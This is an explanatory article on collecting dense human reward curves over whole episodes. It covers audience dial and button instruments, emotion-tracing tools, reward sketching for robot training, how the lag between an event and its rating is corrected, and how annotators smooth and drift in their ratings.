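# How reliable and informative are dense human reward annotations over whole trajectories?

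## What a dense reward annotation is and how it is collected

A dense reward annotation is a curve that records one person's judgement of how well things are going at every moment of an episode. The episode may be a robot's attempt to stack two blocks, a film trailer, a married couple's conversation or a presidential debate. The person either draws the curve with a mouse or turns a dial while the episode plays. Audience researchers were using this method by the end of the 1930s, and psychologists of emotion took it up in the 1980s. Robot engineers adopted it later, to train robots to do what people want.

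### Rewards and comparisons

A trajectory, or episode, is the recorded sequence of what an agent (a person or a program) did from start to end. In DeepMind's robot experiments, reported in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019), a full episode lasted 20 seconds and had 200 steps. For each step, the team stored camera images, readings from the robot's own sensors and the movement command.

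A reward is a number that measures how good a step was. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a system to maximize its total reward over an episode. In a video game, the score provides this number. A robot arm in a laboratory has no score, and no sensor measures how neatly a cloth is folded. So people judge a sample of episodes, and engineers train a reward model on their judgements. The model predicts, from the images and other observations, the judgement a person would have given, so it can score all the episodes that nobody has time to watch.

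The usual way to get those judgements is the pairwise comparison, in which a person looks at two episodes, or two short clips, and picks the better one. To turn picks into numbers, engineers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R(A) is the total reward of episode A and R(B) that of episode B, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

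Suppose A has a total of 3 and B has a total of 2. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, meaning that about 73 people in 100 should choose A. Totals of 103 and 102 would give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference. Training adjusts the reward model until the probabilities fit the choices people made.

Because R(A) is a sum, a single comparison of two 200-step episodes provides at most one bit of information to constrain 400 separate rewards. If one episode lost because the robot gripped the block badly in the fourth second, the comparison doesn't show when the mistake happened. The model can identify the bad grip only from many other pairs in which episodes with bad grips keep losing. This is the credit assignment problem in reinforcement learning, and it is the main reason to collect a reward curve instead of a comparison. A curve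 that rises as the gripper closes and falls as the block drops may show directly which moments deserve credit or blame.

Whether a reward curve solves the credit problem depends a good deal on the annotation tool used to produce it. In stacking, as Cabi and colleagues point out, the robot must grasp the first block in a way that allows it to set the block down safely later. An annotator watching for the first time may see nothing wrong with the grip until the block slips, and will lower the curve at the slip. An annotator who knows the ending can go back and lower the curve at the grip.

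### Buttons and dials for audiences

The ancestor of all these instruments is the Program Analyzer, which Frank Stanton of the broadcaster CBS and the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld of Columbia University developed to test radio programmes. Hallonquist and Suchman (1944), in *Listening to the Listener*, a chapter of the volume *Radio Research 1942–1943*, give the working details. The listener held a green button in one hand and a red button in the other. Liking the broadcast meant pressing green and keeping it down for as long as the liking lasted; disliking it meant the same with red. Pressing neither meant indifference. Each button moved a pen on a running paper tape, and one machine served ten listeners at a time. (A later history, Mitchell (2015), in *Public Opinion, Thinly Sliced and Served Hot*, gives the machine three buttons, but the 1944 chapter is clear that there were two.)

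The researchers hid the machine and had listeners hold the buttons in their laps, so that nobody could copy a neighbour. After a demonstration and a trial run, they told listeners to "just relax and listen". Afterwards, an interviewer pinned the tape to the wall and went through it with the group, asking for the reason behind each press. The researchers summed the presses into a "program profile", with likes plotted upwards and dislikes downwards. In one comedy for teenagers, 25 listeners were pressing green and 8 were pressing red just after the fifth minute; 24 seconds later, the counts were 20 and 14.

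Hallonquist and Suchman had tried questionnaires, which cost almost nothing, but found that listeners remembered only a few ingredients of a programme and gave too much weight to the end. Stopping the broadcast to ask questions solved the memory problem but disrupted the listening. A radio producer faces the same credit problem, because learning that the audience disliked a show does not reveal which scene to cut.

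No more than 32 per cent of listeners used both buttons in any test. Many used only one, so their not pressing could no longer be read as indifference. Among regular listeners to a type of programme, the parts with more likes had fewer non-presses (a rank correlation of −0.98), which suggests that fans showed dislike by not pressing. Hallonquist and Suchman also tested a finer scale by telling a group of 39 to jiggle the button for extreme liking or disliking, and compared it with a group of 40 on the ordinary scale. The two groups produced similar profiles (a rank correlation of 0.76), but jiggling interfered with listening, and the researchers judged ease of listening more important than the finer scale.

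Finer scales became common anyway, through the use of dials. Breazeale, who worked for a dial manufacturer, dates the main advance to 1965, when a Hollywood test theatre called Preview House opened with dials built into 200 of its 400 seats. The pollster Fred Steeper used dials on the debates between Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter in 1976, and portable sets followed in the early 1980s. Mitchell recounts that by June 2007 CNN was running a live graph of audience reactions under its online broadcast of a primary debate. The best-known current product is the Perception Analyzer.

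*Do touch that dial* (Lawson, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) is a practical guide to collecting continuous ratings with a dial. The participant holds a dial with a scale from 0 to 100, sets it to 50 before the video starts, and turns it continuously to rate a single statement, such as "I trust the speaker". The researcher reads the instructions from a script so that every group hears the same words, and runs a practice round with an unrelated clip. The software records each dial's position at a fixed interval, typically once a second, and draws a running graph on the researcher's laptop. The guide recommends using clips of 30 seconds to three minutes and asking each person to rate only one quality. One researcher described in the guide measured five aspects of trustworthiness by showing the same video to five groups of 30 people and giving each group one aspect to rate, so that no group had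 to watch it five times.

A dial records a rating continuously until it is switched off, even if nobody is holding it. Some participants in the trust study never moved theirs, and a flat line looks the same whether the viewer was calm or had stopped paying attention. Problems like these led some researchers to return to buttons. In *Reliability and Validity of RTR* (real-time response), Papastefanou (2013) reports that Maier and Faas (2003) doubted that anyone knows exactly what a person with a dial is responding to, and worried that people do not keep resetting it. A viewer who turns the dial to 80 for a good joke may leave it there. A button avoids this because letting go of it ends the rating.

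The media researcher John Baggaley argued in 1987, in a passage that Mitchell quotes, that a practically infinite scale does not make dial ratings more reliable, because people constantly overshoot and undershoot on it. His argument and the jiggling trial of the 1940s both suggest that a device can record more values than a person can use while also watching something.

### Joysticks, mice and keys for emotion

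In 1983 the psychologists Levenson and Gottman showed married couples a video of their own conversation and had them turn a dial to rate how they had felt at each moment, on a single scale from negative to positive. Cowie, McKeown and Douglas-Cowie (2012), in *Tracing emotion*, believe this was the first systematic report of such a method in emotion research.

The next generation of tools recorded two dimensions at once. *FEELTRACE* (Cowie, Douglas-Cowie and colleagues, 2000) presented a tool for recording the emotion that an observer perceives in someone else's speech. The screen shows the video on the left and a circle on the right. The circle's vertical axis is activation, from very active at the top to very passive at the bottom, and its horizontal axis is evaluation, from very negative on the left to very positive on the right. The annotator moves a coloured disc around the circle with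 the mouse. The disc turns red towards the negative side, green towards the positive, yellow towards the active and blue towards the passive, and it leaves a trail of shrinking circles. Words such as "bored" and "excited" sit inside the circle as landmarks. Annotators first go through a step-by-step introduction with examples, which also helps the researchers exclude the few people who use the circle very eccentrically.

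The decorations let annotators see at a glance where they are in the circle, so that they can look back at the video. This partly worked. The team plotted the spread of different observers' average ratings for each clip as an ellipse, which was about a fifth as wide as the circle. About 25 such ellipses fit into the space, so annotators can distinguish about as many states with the tool as with a vocabulary of 20 emotion words.

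Other similar tools use a joystick. Ahmad and Khan (2022), in *A Survey on Physiological Signal Based Emotion Recognition*, mention EMuJoy, which works with a mouse or joystick, and DARMA, which records two dimensions from a joystick. They consider the joystick's return spring an advantage because it moves the rating back to the middle when the annotator lets go. The spring addresses the complaint that annotators don't reset dials, but it also means they have to hold the stick in place during a long good stretch. Ahmad and Khan also infer that people respond faster with a joystick than with a mouse, but the two databases they compare used different material, so the hardware may explain little of the difference.

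Rating two dimensions at once proved demanding. Teams in Sydney and Belfast tried three and gave up, according to Cowie, McKeown and Douglas-Cowie. Most later tools went back to one. Melhart, Liapis and Yannakakis (2019), in *PAGAN*, attribute this to mental load and add that annotators can neglect one dimension in favour of the other. Gtrace, the direct successor of FEELtrace, has the same coloured disc and shrinking tail, but the disc moves only left and right in a rectangle with labelled dividing lines.

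PAGAN is a website where annotators use the up and down arrow keys to record their ratings with one of three tools. Its version of Gtrace has a bounded scale with lines that suggest seven grades, and the cursor leaves a mark that slowly fades. RankTrace has no upper or lower limit and keeps the whole curve on the screen, so annotators can look back at the graph they have drawn of their experience. BTrace records only changes, with a green blob for "more" and a red one for "less". Melhart and colleagues had 36 people annotate three two-minute videos each, with the tools assigned at random, and then asked which tools were the most and least intuitive. RankTrace got 16 votes for most intuitive, Gtrace 8 and BTrace 5. BTrace, the simplest tool, also got the most votes for least intuitive, with 17. People seem to find it harder to decide whether something has changed than to move a line up or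 down.

### Reward sketching

Unlike all of these, the instrument that Cabi and colleagues built for robots lets the annotator control the position in the video. The screen shows a frame of the recorded episode above an empty strip whose horizontal axis is time. The annotator draws a curve by moving the cursor along the strip, and the picture changes to the frame at the cursor's position. Moving back and forth through a recording like this is called scrubbing. The height of the curve, from 0 to 1, represents perceived progress towards completing the task. A green zone at the top is reserved for success, and annotators are instructed to draw the curve inside it at every moment when the robot has achieved the goal.

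One annotator can rate hundreds of frames per minute, so a 200-step episode takes about a minute or less. The team collected sketches for 894 episodes of lifting a green block, 1,201 of stacking it on a red one and 585 of lifting a cloth. The dataset held about 37,900 block episodes, so even for stacking, people sketched only about 3 per cent. A reward model scored the rest. The team trained it on the ranking of moments within an episode rather than the exact heights of the sketches.

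The choice of episodes to sketch also matters. Annotators started with demonstrations, in which a human steers the robot, then sketched episodes from trained agents and from other tasks so that the reward model would also learn from failures and irrelevant behaviour. Early reward models often gave high scores to unwanted behaviour, so an annotator sketched some of those episodes and the team retrained the model, usually two or three times per task. In a separate experiment, the annotator sketched episodes while a robot learned to plug in a USB stick. Starting from 100 sketched demonstrations, the robot passed 80 per cent success within eight hours, with about 65 further sketches. This shows that sketches can provide enough feedback to learn the task, but the experiment didn't test whether a form of feedback that takes less effort would also have worked.

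Cabi and colleagues say the method suits tasks in which a person can reliably judge which of two moments is better, which includes most object manipulation. They expect trouble with tasks in which variable speed matters, and with cyclic motion such as walking. The reason is probably that a single moment has to show how far the task has progressed. A half-built stack does show this, but a leg looks the same in its tenth stride as in its third, and a still frame shows little about how fast a gripper is moving. Their reward model has the same limitation, since it has no memory and scores each moment from that moment's observations.

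Walking can be annotated with a curve that rates how well the robot is walking at each moment. A viewer with a dial could keep it at 80 while the robot walks well. A progress curve doesn't work for walking because it must start low and end high.

### The choices that separate the instruments

| Instrument | What the hand moves | Timing | Scale | Dimensions | Past ratings on view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
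| Program Analyzer | two buttons | real time | like, dislike, neither | one | no |
| Perception Analyzer | dial | real time | bounded, 0 to 100 | one | no |
| FEELtrace | mouse | real time | bounded circle | two | a shrinking trail |
| Gtrace | mouse, or keys in PAGAN | real time | bounded | one | a shrinking or fading trail |
| RankTrace | wheel, or keys in PAGAN | real time | unbounded | one | whole curve |
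| BTrace | keys | real time | up or down | one | whole record |
| Reward sketching | mouse | scrubbing | bounded, 0 to 1 | one | whole curve |

Real-time rating and scrubbing suit different purposes. A broadcaster wants the reactions of someone who does not know what comes next, because the audience at home will not know either. Someone training a robot wants the annotator to judge with hindsight, which scrubbing allows. Scrubbing also lets the annotator assign a value to the exact frame it belongs to, whereas a dial rating lags behind the event by the time it takes to notice, decide and move the hand. However, scrubbing cannot be used to rate events live.

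On a bounded scale, a viewer who turns the dial to 95 for the first exciting scene has almost no room left to rate a later one higher. *The Arousal video Game AnnotatIoN (AGAIN) Dataset* (2021) argues that RankTrace's unbounded scale removes much of the guesswork because there is always room above and below. But one person's 40 is then not comparable to another's, so researchers have to rescale each curve or use only its rises and falls. Reward sketching uses a bounded scale, but running out of room is less of a problem because the annotator can go back and lower the earlier part of the curve. Its green zone also gives the top of the scale a fixed meaning, which a label like "very exciting" does not.

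RankTrace, which Lopes and colleagues devised before PAGAN existed, keeps the past curve in view so that annotators can compare the present with it. Melhart and colleagues made their own BTrace show its whole record for the same reason. But annotators can't watch the video while they look at the curve. At the other extreme, Cowie, McKeown and Douglas-Cowie describe a slider that pushes back against the hand. No pressure on it is read as complete absorption in the performance, because an absorbed viewer would forget about the slider. Cowie and colleagues add that very little is known about which style of interface is better. Sketching mostly avoids the problem of dividing attention between curve and video, because the picture stays still while the annotator looks at the curve.

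A reward is a single number, but researchers may want separate curves for, say, how fast a robot works and how gently. The difficulty of rating two or three axes at once with FEELtrace and the dials suggests collecting those curves in separate passes or from separate people.

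## The delay between an event and its rating

A person who rates an episode while it plays always changes the rating a little after the event that prompted the change. This delay, called the reaction lag, averages roughly two to four seconds in studies of emotion, which is longer than many of the events that a robot engineer wants to reward. A reward model trained on the raw ratings therefore learns to reward whatever was on the screen when the rating rose, instead of the good event that came before it.

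### Noticing, deciding and moving

The annotator has to notice an event, decide how it affects the rating, and move their hand. Noticing and moving are quick. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, trained game-playing programs with live human feedback and assumed that nobody can respond in less than 0.2 seconds. They took this from a 1984 study by the psychologist William Hockley, in which people searched a display and pressed a button to report their decision. Response times ranged from a few tenths of a second to about 1.5 seconds and increased with the number of items.

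Judging an emotion takes longer. In *Correcting Time-Continuous Emotional Labels by Modeling the Reaction Lag of Evaluators*, Mariooryad and Busso (2015) studied SEMAINE, a database of filmed conversations between volunteers and operators playing characters. Annotators had rated the volunteers with FEELtrace, one dimension at a time. Mariooryad and Busso picked five moments of unmistakable emotion and measured how long each of six annotators' ratings took to respond. The average lag was 3.18 seconds for activation (also called arousal) and 3.45 seconds for valence (negative to positive). Most single lags fell between one and six seconds. If noticing and moving take well under a second, deciding must take up most of the rest. Mariooryad and Busso expect the same problem in continuous ratings of music.

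A study of laughter more directly separates the effect of judgement from that of hand movement. In *Impact of annotation modality on label quality and model performance*, Vargas-Quiros, Cabrera-Quiros and colleagues (2022) had 48 people hold down a key whenever a marked person in a short clip was laughing. The same people also held down a key whenever a circle was on the screen. They pressed at nearly the same moment for the circle, but their timing varied much more for the laughs. Both tasks used the same hand movement, so the extra variation probably comes from different ideas of when a laugh begins.

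The apparent speed advantage of joysticks over mice may come from the model used to detect emotion rather than from faster ratings. Ahmad and Khan compare two studies. In one, shifting joystick ratings by 0.25 seconds improved an emotion detector, while longer shifts made it worse. In the other, a two-second shift helped with mouse ratings. But the joystick study used a recurrent neural network, which has a memory and can learn to account for part of the lag, so the 0.25-second shift may have corrected only the remaining lag.

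### What a two-second lag does to a reward label

Suppose a robot grasps a block between 5.0 and 6.0 seconds (steps 51 to 60) of a 20-second episode with 10 steps per second, like those in DeepMind's experiments. An annotator with a two-second lag turns the dial up at 7.0 seconds and back down at 8.0, so the high labels land on steps 71 to 80 and miss all ten grasping steps. If the robot is knocking the block against the table during those later steps, the reward model learns to assign high reward to knocking. The labels for the last 20 steps arrive after the episode has ended and are lost unless the software keeps recording.

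The delay affects long events much less. If the robot had done something well for ten seconds, 80 per cent of the high labels would still land on the right steps. But a curve is supposed to locate brief events, where the delay misplaces a larger share of the labels.

The problem is as bad in real data. Half of the speaking turns in SEMAINE last less than 2.76 seconds, so the average uncorrected rating over a turn mostly reflects what came before it. The laughs in the Vargas-Quiros study lasted 1.14 seconds on average.

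One option is to leave the ratings where they are and train a model with memory to handle the delay. Ringeval and colleagues found in *Prediction of Asynchronous Dimensional Emotion Ratings from Audiovisual and Physiological Data* that a recurrent network could do so, though it needed a longer stretch of video to predict valence than arousal. But a network trained this way learns to predict the delayed ratings, so its predictions lag behind events too. In robot training, a reward that arrives two seconds late is credited to the wrong action. DeepMind's reward model had no memory, so it couldn't have learned even to reproduce the lag. Anyone training a reward model therefore has to shift the labels before training or build the delay into the model explicitly.

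### Choosing a single shift

The simplest correction moves the whole curve earlier by a fixed number of steps, N, though choosing N is difficult. The engineer drops the first N labels and the last N observations, then pairs up what remains. In the example above, N is 20, which leaves 180 usable pairs out of 200.

Cross-correlation is the standard tool. It compares the rating curve y with some reference curve x at many different shifts and picks the shift at which the two match best:

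$$\hat{\tau} = \arg\max_{\tau}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(x(t),\, y(t+\tau)\big)$$

If the reference x is another annotator's curve, the method removes only the difference between the two annotators' lags. When one annotator lags by three seconds and the other by four, aligning them leaves both three seconds late. To remove the shared lag, x has to come from the recording itself, such as a measurement of the speaker's smile. In robotics, it could be the moment the gripper closes. Choosing such a signal requires already knowing something the annotator responds to, which is easy for a grasp but hard for something like neatness.

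Mariooryad and Busso replaced correlation with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Their reference was a set of 20 facial muscle movements, which software estimated for every frame. If the movements and ratings together follow a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the mutual information at shift τ is

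$$I(X;Y_\tau) = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\det(\Sigma_X)\,\det(\Sigma_Y)}{\det(\Sigma)}$$

Here Σ_X is the covariance matrix of the facial movements, Σ_Y that of the shifted ratings, and Σ that of both together. With a single facial movement and a single rating, this reduces to −½ log(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation, so the best shift is the one with the strongest correlation, positive or negative. Unlike a single correlation, the method can use all 20 movements at once. It still detects only linear relationships, but an earlier version without the normality assumption gave similar results.

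Mariooryad and Busso tested shifts from 0 to 15 seconds in 40-millisecond steps on 44 sessions. They chose the first peak in mutual information rather than the highest, to favour short delays. The shared lag was about 4.6 seconds for activation and 4.3 for valence. These lags are longer than those measured by hand, perhaps because the hand measurements record when a curve starts to respond, while the method aligns the whole slow rise that follows.

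The estimated delays for individual annotators ranged from 1.4 to 10.9 seconds. The annotator with the longest estimate was also the slowest by hand measurement, but that person's hand-measured lag for valence averaged 5.3 seconds, about half the estimate. The method therefore seems better at ranking annotators by delay than at measuring how long each delay is.

To test whether the corrections help, Mariooryad and Busso trained classifiers to sort 1,049 stretches of speech into emotional classes, using either the face or the voice. The table gives the percentage sorted correctly when there were two classes.

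| Input and dimension | No shift | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Mutual information, one shared lag | Mutual information, one lag per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, activation | 60.4 | 60.3 | 59.9 | 59.1 | 61.6 | 59.3 |
| Face, valence | 67.5 | 68.5 | 72.4 | 70.2 | 70.8 | 71.4 |
| Face, both | 55.8 | 59.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 | 63.0 | 61.0 |
| Voice, activation | 55.4 | 56.6 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 59.7 | 58.1 |
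| Voice, valence | 66.4 | 66.8 | 66.7 | 68.1 | 66.3 | 67.8 |
| Voice, both | 48.1 | 50.1 | 52.2 | 54.1 | 51.9 | 52.6 |

Without a shift, the face classifier for both dimensions did no better than always guessing the larger class, which held 593 of the 1,049 stretches. Correcting the lag clearly helps, but how one estimates it seems to matter much less. Across all the tasks, including those with three and four classes, a fixed three-second shift did about as well as the mutual-information method, and with the voice it did better than the shared estimate. This is because the mutual information barely changes between three seconds and its peak. Rating curves move so slowly that shifting them by another second changes them little (see the next section).

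In this test, Mariooryad and Busso shifted the test labels as well as the training labels, and recomputed the classes each time. The gains therefore show that shifted ratings fit the faces and voices better, but not that they match the true times of the events.

### Letting a network learn the delay

Khorram, McInnis and Mower Provost (2019), in *Jointly Aligning and Predicting Continuous Emotion Annotations*, first searched for the delay between speech and rating that gave the best predictions. They used two collections of recorded video calls, each rated by six annotators. RECOLA has 27 French speakers, and in SEWA pairs of German speakers discuss an advertisement. They trained a small network to predict the ratings from the speech, once for each delay from 0 to 6 seconds in steps of 0.4. Predictions were best at 2.4 seconds for arousal and 2 seconds for valence, though for valence anything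 up to 3.2 seconds did equally well.

These numbers depend on the model and dataset, so they are only a rough guide to how far people's ratings lag behind events. The small network looked at two seconds of speech at a time, so it could correct for some of the lag without a shift. Khorram and colleagues also mention that Huang and colleagues, in a 2015 emotion-recognition competition, found that shifts of four seconds for arousal and two for valence worked best.

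Searching is also slow, because every candidate shift needs its own network. So Khorram and colleagues made the delay a number that the network learns along with everything else. The network first predicts the rating that an annotator with no lag would give. A final layer then delays this prediction by τ seconds and smooths it, and training compares the result with the real, late rating. Written out, with F for the undelayed prediction and ∗ for convolution (a sliding weighted average), the output is

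$$\hat{y}(t) = F(t) * h(t-\tau), \qquad h(t) = 2f_c\,\mathrm{sinc}(2f_c t)$$

where sinc(x) is sin(πx)/(πx) and f_c is the highest frequency that the layer lets through. A pure delay has no useful gradient, so training could not adjust it little by little. The sinc function is a smooth stand-in that can slide.

The team trained twenty networks for each combination of dataset and dimension, starting from random delays of up to 20 seconds. In 45 to 80 per cent of the runs, the delay settled between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds, which agrees with the search. The other runs got stuck at other values, so the method needs several runs. Delays that started at negative values, as if annotators responded before the event, tended to drift to positive ones.

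Next, the team let the network use many delays at once. It produces several candidate rating curves from the speech, delays each by its own learned amount, and blends them with weights that change from moment to moment. This means a laugh can have a short delay and an ambiguous sentence a long one. Good predictions needed at least 8 delays for arousal and 16 for valence. On RECOLA, the agreement between predicted and actual valence (1 is perfect, 0 is unrelated) rose from 0.419 with the team's earlier network to 0.475, and on SEWA it rose from 0.336 to 0.432. Arousal improved less, and on SEWA the improvement was not statistically significant.

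This is good evidence that one delay is too few, but weaker evidence that people have 8 or 16. Each added delay also gives the network another candidate curve to blend, which might improve its predictions even if every delay were the same.

### Calibration clips with known onsets

All these methods infer the lag from a model of what annotators respond to, but Vargas-Quiros and colleagues measured it. They used clips of about seven seconds from a networking event in Delft. Each annotator saw some clips with sound only, some with picture only and some with both. The team mixed in six calibration clips, two of each kind, which were the same for everyone. They had already marked the start and end of each laugh in these six clips by drawing intervals along the audio waveform in ELAN, a program for labelling recordings. The team calculated each annotator's average delay by comparing the marked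 times with the annotator's key presses, then moved all of that annotator's labels earlier by this amount.

This method is probably the best of the simple ones for robot training. It needs no face tracker or assumption about which sensor matters, and it measures the lag on the actual task. The circle test suggests that a simple reaction test would be a poor substitute, because it leaves out most of the process of deciding on a rating. A robotics team could insert a few episodes in which the block drops at a known step.

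Six clips give only a rough average of a person's lag, however. The error in that average is about 40 per cent of the spread in lags between clips, so if lags vary by 1.5 seconds from clip to clip, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.6 seconds, or six robot steps. A single average per person also ignores any difference between clips with and without sound, and the annotators agreed less about when a laugh started if they could only see it. They agreed even less about when laughs ended, with or without sound, so a correction that works where a curve rises may not work where it falls.

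### How TAMER spreads one signal over several steps

Live training poses a further problem, because the program has to learn from each signal as it arrives. Knox and Stone built TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in which a trainer watches a program act and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The program learns to predict the trainer's approval and picks the action with the highest predicted approval. In Tetris, the program placed less than one piece per second, so the trainer could judge each placement separately. In Mountain Car, a game in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the program acted about every 150 milliseconds, which was too fast for anyone to label single actions.

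Knox and Stone's solution was to give every recent step a share of the signal equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to that step. Let f(x) be the probability density of the delay. If a step began t_i seconds before the key press and ended t_{i−1} seconds before it, its credit is

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx, \qquad \sum_i c_i = 1$$

The Mountain Car experiments treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely, so the probability density f is 2.5 in that range and 0 elsewhere. If the trainer presses the key just as a step ends, that step covers the last 0.15 seconds and gets no credit, because it is too recent for the trainer to have responded to it. The step before it covers 0.15 to 0.30 seconds ago. Only the part from 0.20 to 0.30 counts, so the step gets 0.10 × 2.5 = 0.25. The next two steps back get 0.375 each. The program then averages the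 steps' features, weighted by credit, predicts the trainer's approval from that average, and adjusts its model according to the error.

Spreading has an advantage over shifting when the lag is uncertain. In the earlier example of the one-second grasp, if the annotator's delay could be anything from one to three seconds, a signal that arrives two seconds after the middle of the grasp gives 5 per cent of its credit to each of 20 steps, ten of which are the grasp. Half the credit is misplaced, but over many episodes the steps before and after the grasp will vary while the grasp itself keeps being rewarded. Spreading assumes that each signal is a response to one step, which fits a key press better than a dial because people do not always reset a dial.

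Knox and Stone assumed the delay of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds from response-time studies and did not measure their own trainers. In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) proposed a more realistic shape, a gamma distribution with parameters 2.0 and 0.28, which rises quickly and has a long tail of slow responses. They also suggested adjusting the curve to each trainer with a short visual search test. Either version is far shorter than the three seconds that Mariooryad and Busso measured for emotion. Trainers of a simple game may be that much faster because they know what a good move looks like before they see it.

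Programs with human trainers did better on average than a standard learning algorithm tuned to learn within 3 episodes. For the first five episodes, they also did better than one tuned to learn within 20. But Knox and Stone didn't compare different delay distributions, and small timing errors do little harm in Mountain Car. The car often has to keep pushing in the same direction for many steps, so credit assigned to a neighbouring step will often reward the same action.

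### Lags that vary and ratings that come early

Shifting ratings by a constant amount can only remove the average lag. Mariooryad and Busso measured lags by hand and found that one annotator responded to a change in activation after 0.96 seconds in one session and after 6.72 seconds in another. A typical annotator's lag varied across events with a standard deviation of 1.73 seconds, compared with 1.30 seconds across annotators responding to the same event. Knowing the event is therefore more useful for predicting the lag than knowing the annotator.

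For the robot, 1.73 seconds is 17 steps. Suppose an engineer shifts the rating curve by exactly the annotator's average lag, and the remaining errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.73 seconds. The label for a one-second grasp would then miss the grasp completely about 56% of the time. This is only an illustration, because it relies on five events in emotional conversations, and a dropped block is easier to judge than a change of mood. But it shows why a good correction for the average lag can improve a classifier and still put the rating for a brief event on the wrong steps.

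The delay apparently depends partly on the event, with annotators responding faster to a laugh than to ordinary speech. When Khorram and colleagues looked only at laughter, predictions got considerably worse once they allowed delays beyond 2.5 seconds for arousal or 1.5 seconds for valence. For the recordings as a whole, predictions kept improving up to 7.5 seconds. If the same is true of robots, annotators will respond quickly to a crash and slowly to a slightly clumsy grip, and shifting all ratings by the same amount will misalign at least one of them.

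Time warping stretches and squeezes parts of one curve until it lines up with another, so it can allow for a delay that varies along the curve. Mariooryad and Busso describe a version by Nicolaou and colleagues that uses facial cues as well as the other annotators' curves. Such flexible methods need a dependable reference because they may also align a curve with an event that the annotator never noticed. In the SEMAINE measurements, some annotators did not respond at all to some of the five events.

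Annotators can also respond to an event before it happens. Knox and colleagues argue that trainers respond to what they expect the learner to do next, like a dog owner who shouts "No!" when the dog looks at a cupcake. They cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which trainers could reward a simulated kitchen robot for specific objects. When the robot faced an empty bowl or tray, 15 of 18 trainers rewarded it for that object, although the robot had never handled the object. In interviews, trainers confirmed that they were rewarding what the robot was about to do.

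Shifting ratings earlier to correct for delay increases the error when the annotator has anticipated the event. If an annotator turns the dial up one second before the grasp and the engineer moves the curve two seconds earlier, the label ends up three seconds, or 30 steps, too early. Early ratings may be common because robot arms are slow and their next move is often obvious. Knox and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide the credit between past and expected actions.

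### Why scrubbing should help

Reward sketching should remove most of the lag, because an annotator can pause on a frame and take any amount of time to rate it without shifting the label to a later frame. This also accounts for hard events taking longer to rate than easy ones, which shifting all labels by the same amount cannot correct.

Some lag may remain if the annotator draws the curve across the strip in one pass. At 30 seconds for a 200-step episode, the annotator covers about seven steps per second, so a half-second delay puts the label three or four steps late. That is still much less than a 20-step lag, and drawing more slowly or going over the curve again would reduce it further.

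The DeepMind team did not report how accurately its annotators placed events in time. The closest measurement comes from the laughter study, in which Vargas-Quiros and colleagues compared live key presses with times marked at leisure in a recording. But they treated the marked times as correct, so they measured the delay of the key presses, not the accuracy of the marks. A direct and inexpensive test would be to have the same people rate the same episodes with a dial and by sketching, and to compare both curves with the step at which a sensor detected the grasp or the drop.

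## Smoothing, drift and how much independent data a curve holds

Correcting for reaction lag shifts a live rating curve in time but doesn't fix errors in its shape. Brief changes appear too small, the curve drifts while nothing is happening, and raters can score the same sight differently later in the recording. The curve also holds far less information than its number of points suggests, because each rating is nearly the same as the one before.

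### The annotator as a filter

Engineers call a device a low-pass filter if it lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones. A person with a dial works like one, because it takes time to form an opinion and then to move the hand. In the simplest model, the rating closes a fixed fraction a of the gap to its target at every step:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + a\,(x_t - y_{t-1})$$

Here x_t is the rating the annotator would give if nothing slowed them down, and y_t is the rating on the dial. Take a = 0.1 and 10 steps per second. If the robot does well for ten seconds, so that the target jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the dial reaches almost exactly 1. If the robot grasps a block for one second, the dial reaches only 0.65, then takes almost two more seconds to fall below 0.1. For a half-second event, it reaches 0.41. A reward model trained on this curve would undervalue brief successes and give some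 credit to whatever followed them.

The equipment smooths the curve further. Mundnich, Booth and colleagues (2019) point out in *Generating Labels for Regression of Subjective Constructs using Triplet Embeddings* that mice, joysticks and on-screen interfaces are also low-pass filters. Averaging across annotators smooths the curve too. If several annotators respond two to four seconds after a block is dropped, their average falls gradually over two seconds, even if each of them drew a vertical drop.

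If annotators were filters, an engineer could estimate each person's filter and use it to recover the true signal. Gupta and colleagues built such a method, and Mundnich and colleagues tested it on ratings of a known signal (see below). But the simple filter above cannot reproduce everything people do. For example, it cannot overshoot, because it never closes more than the whole gap.

### Rating a green screen

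Nobody knows the correct curve for a conversation or a piece of music, so the error in the ratings can't be measured. In *A Novel Method for Human Bias Correction of Continuous-time Annotations* (2018), Booth, Mundnich and Narayanan avoided this problem by having ten people rate something measurable, the intensity of green in a video that showed only that colour. The annotators moved a slider between 0 and 1 to match the intensity in real time. Task A's video lasted 267 seconds and included stretches of constant colour and very brief extremes. Task B's lasted 178 seconds and had no constant stretches.

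The annotators reliably followed whether the green was getting stronger or weaker, but they were worse at giving it the right value. They overshot fast changes, moved the slider when the colour was constant, and gave the same shade different values at different times. Booth and Narayanan (2024), in *People make mistakes*, suggest that people move the slider during constant stretches to make it match what they see. If so, the overshooting and the movement during constant stretches may both happen because annotators move the slider too far and notice only after the colour has stopped changing. In robot training, this late correction would make the reward fall slightly while the robot holds a block still.

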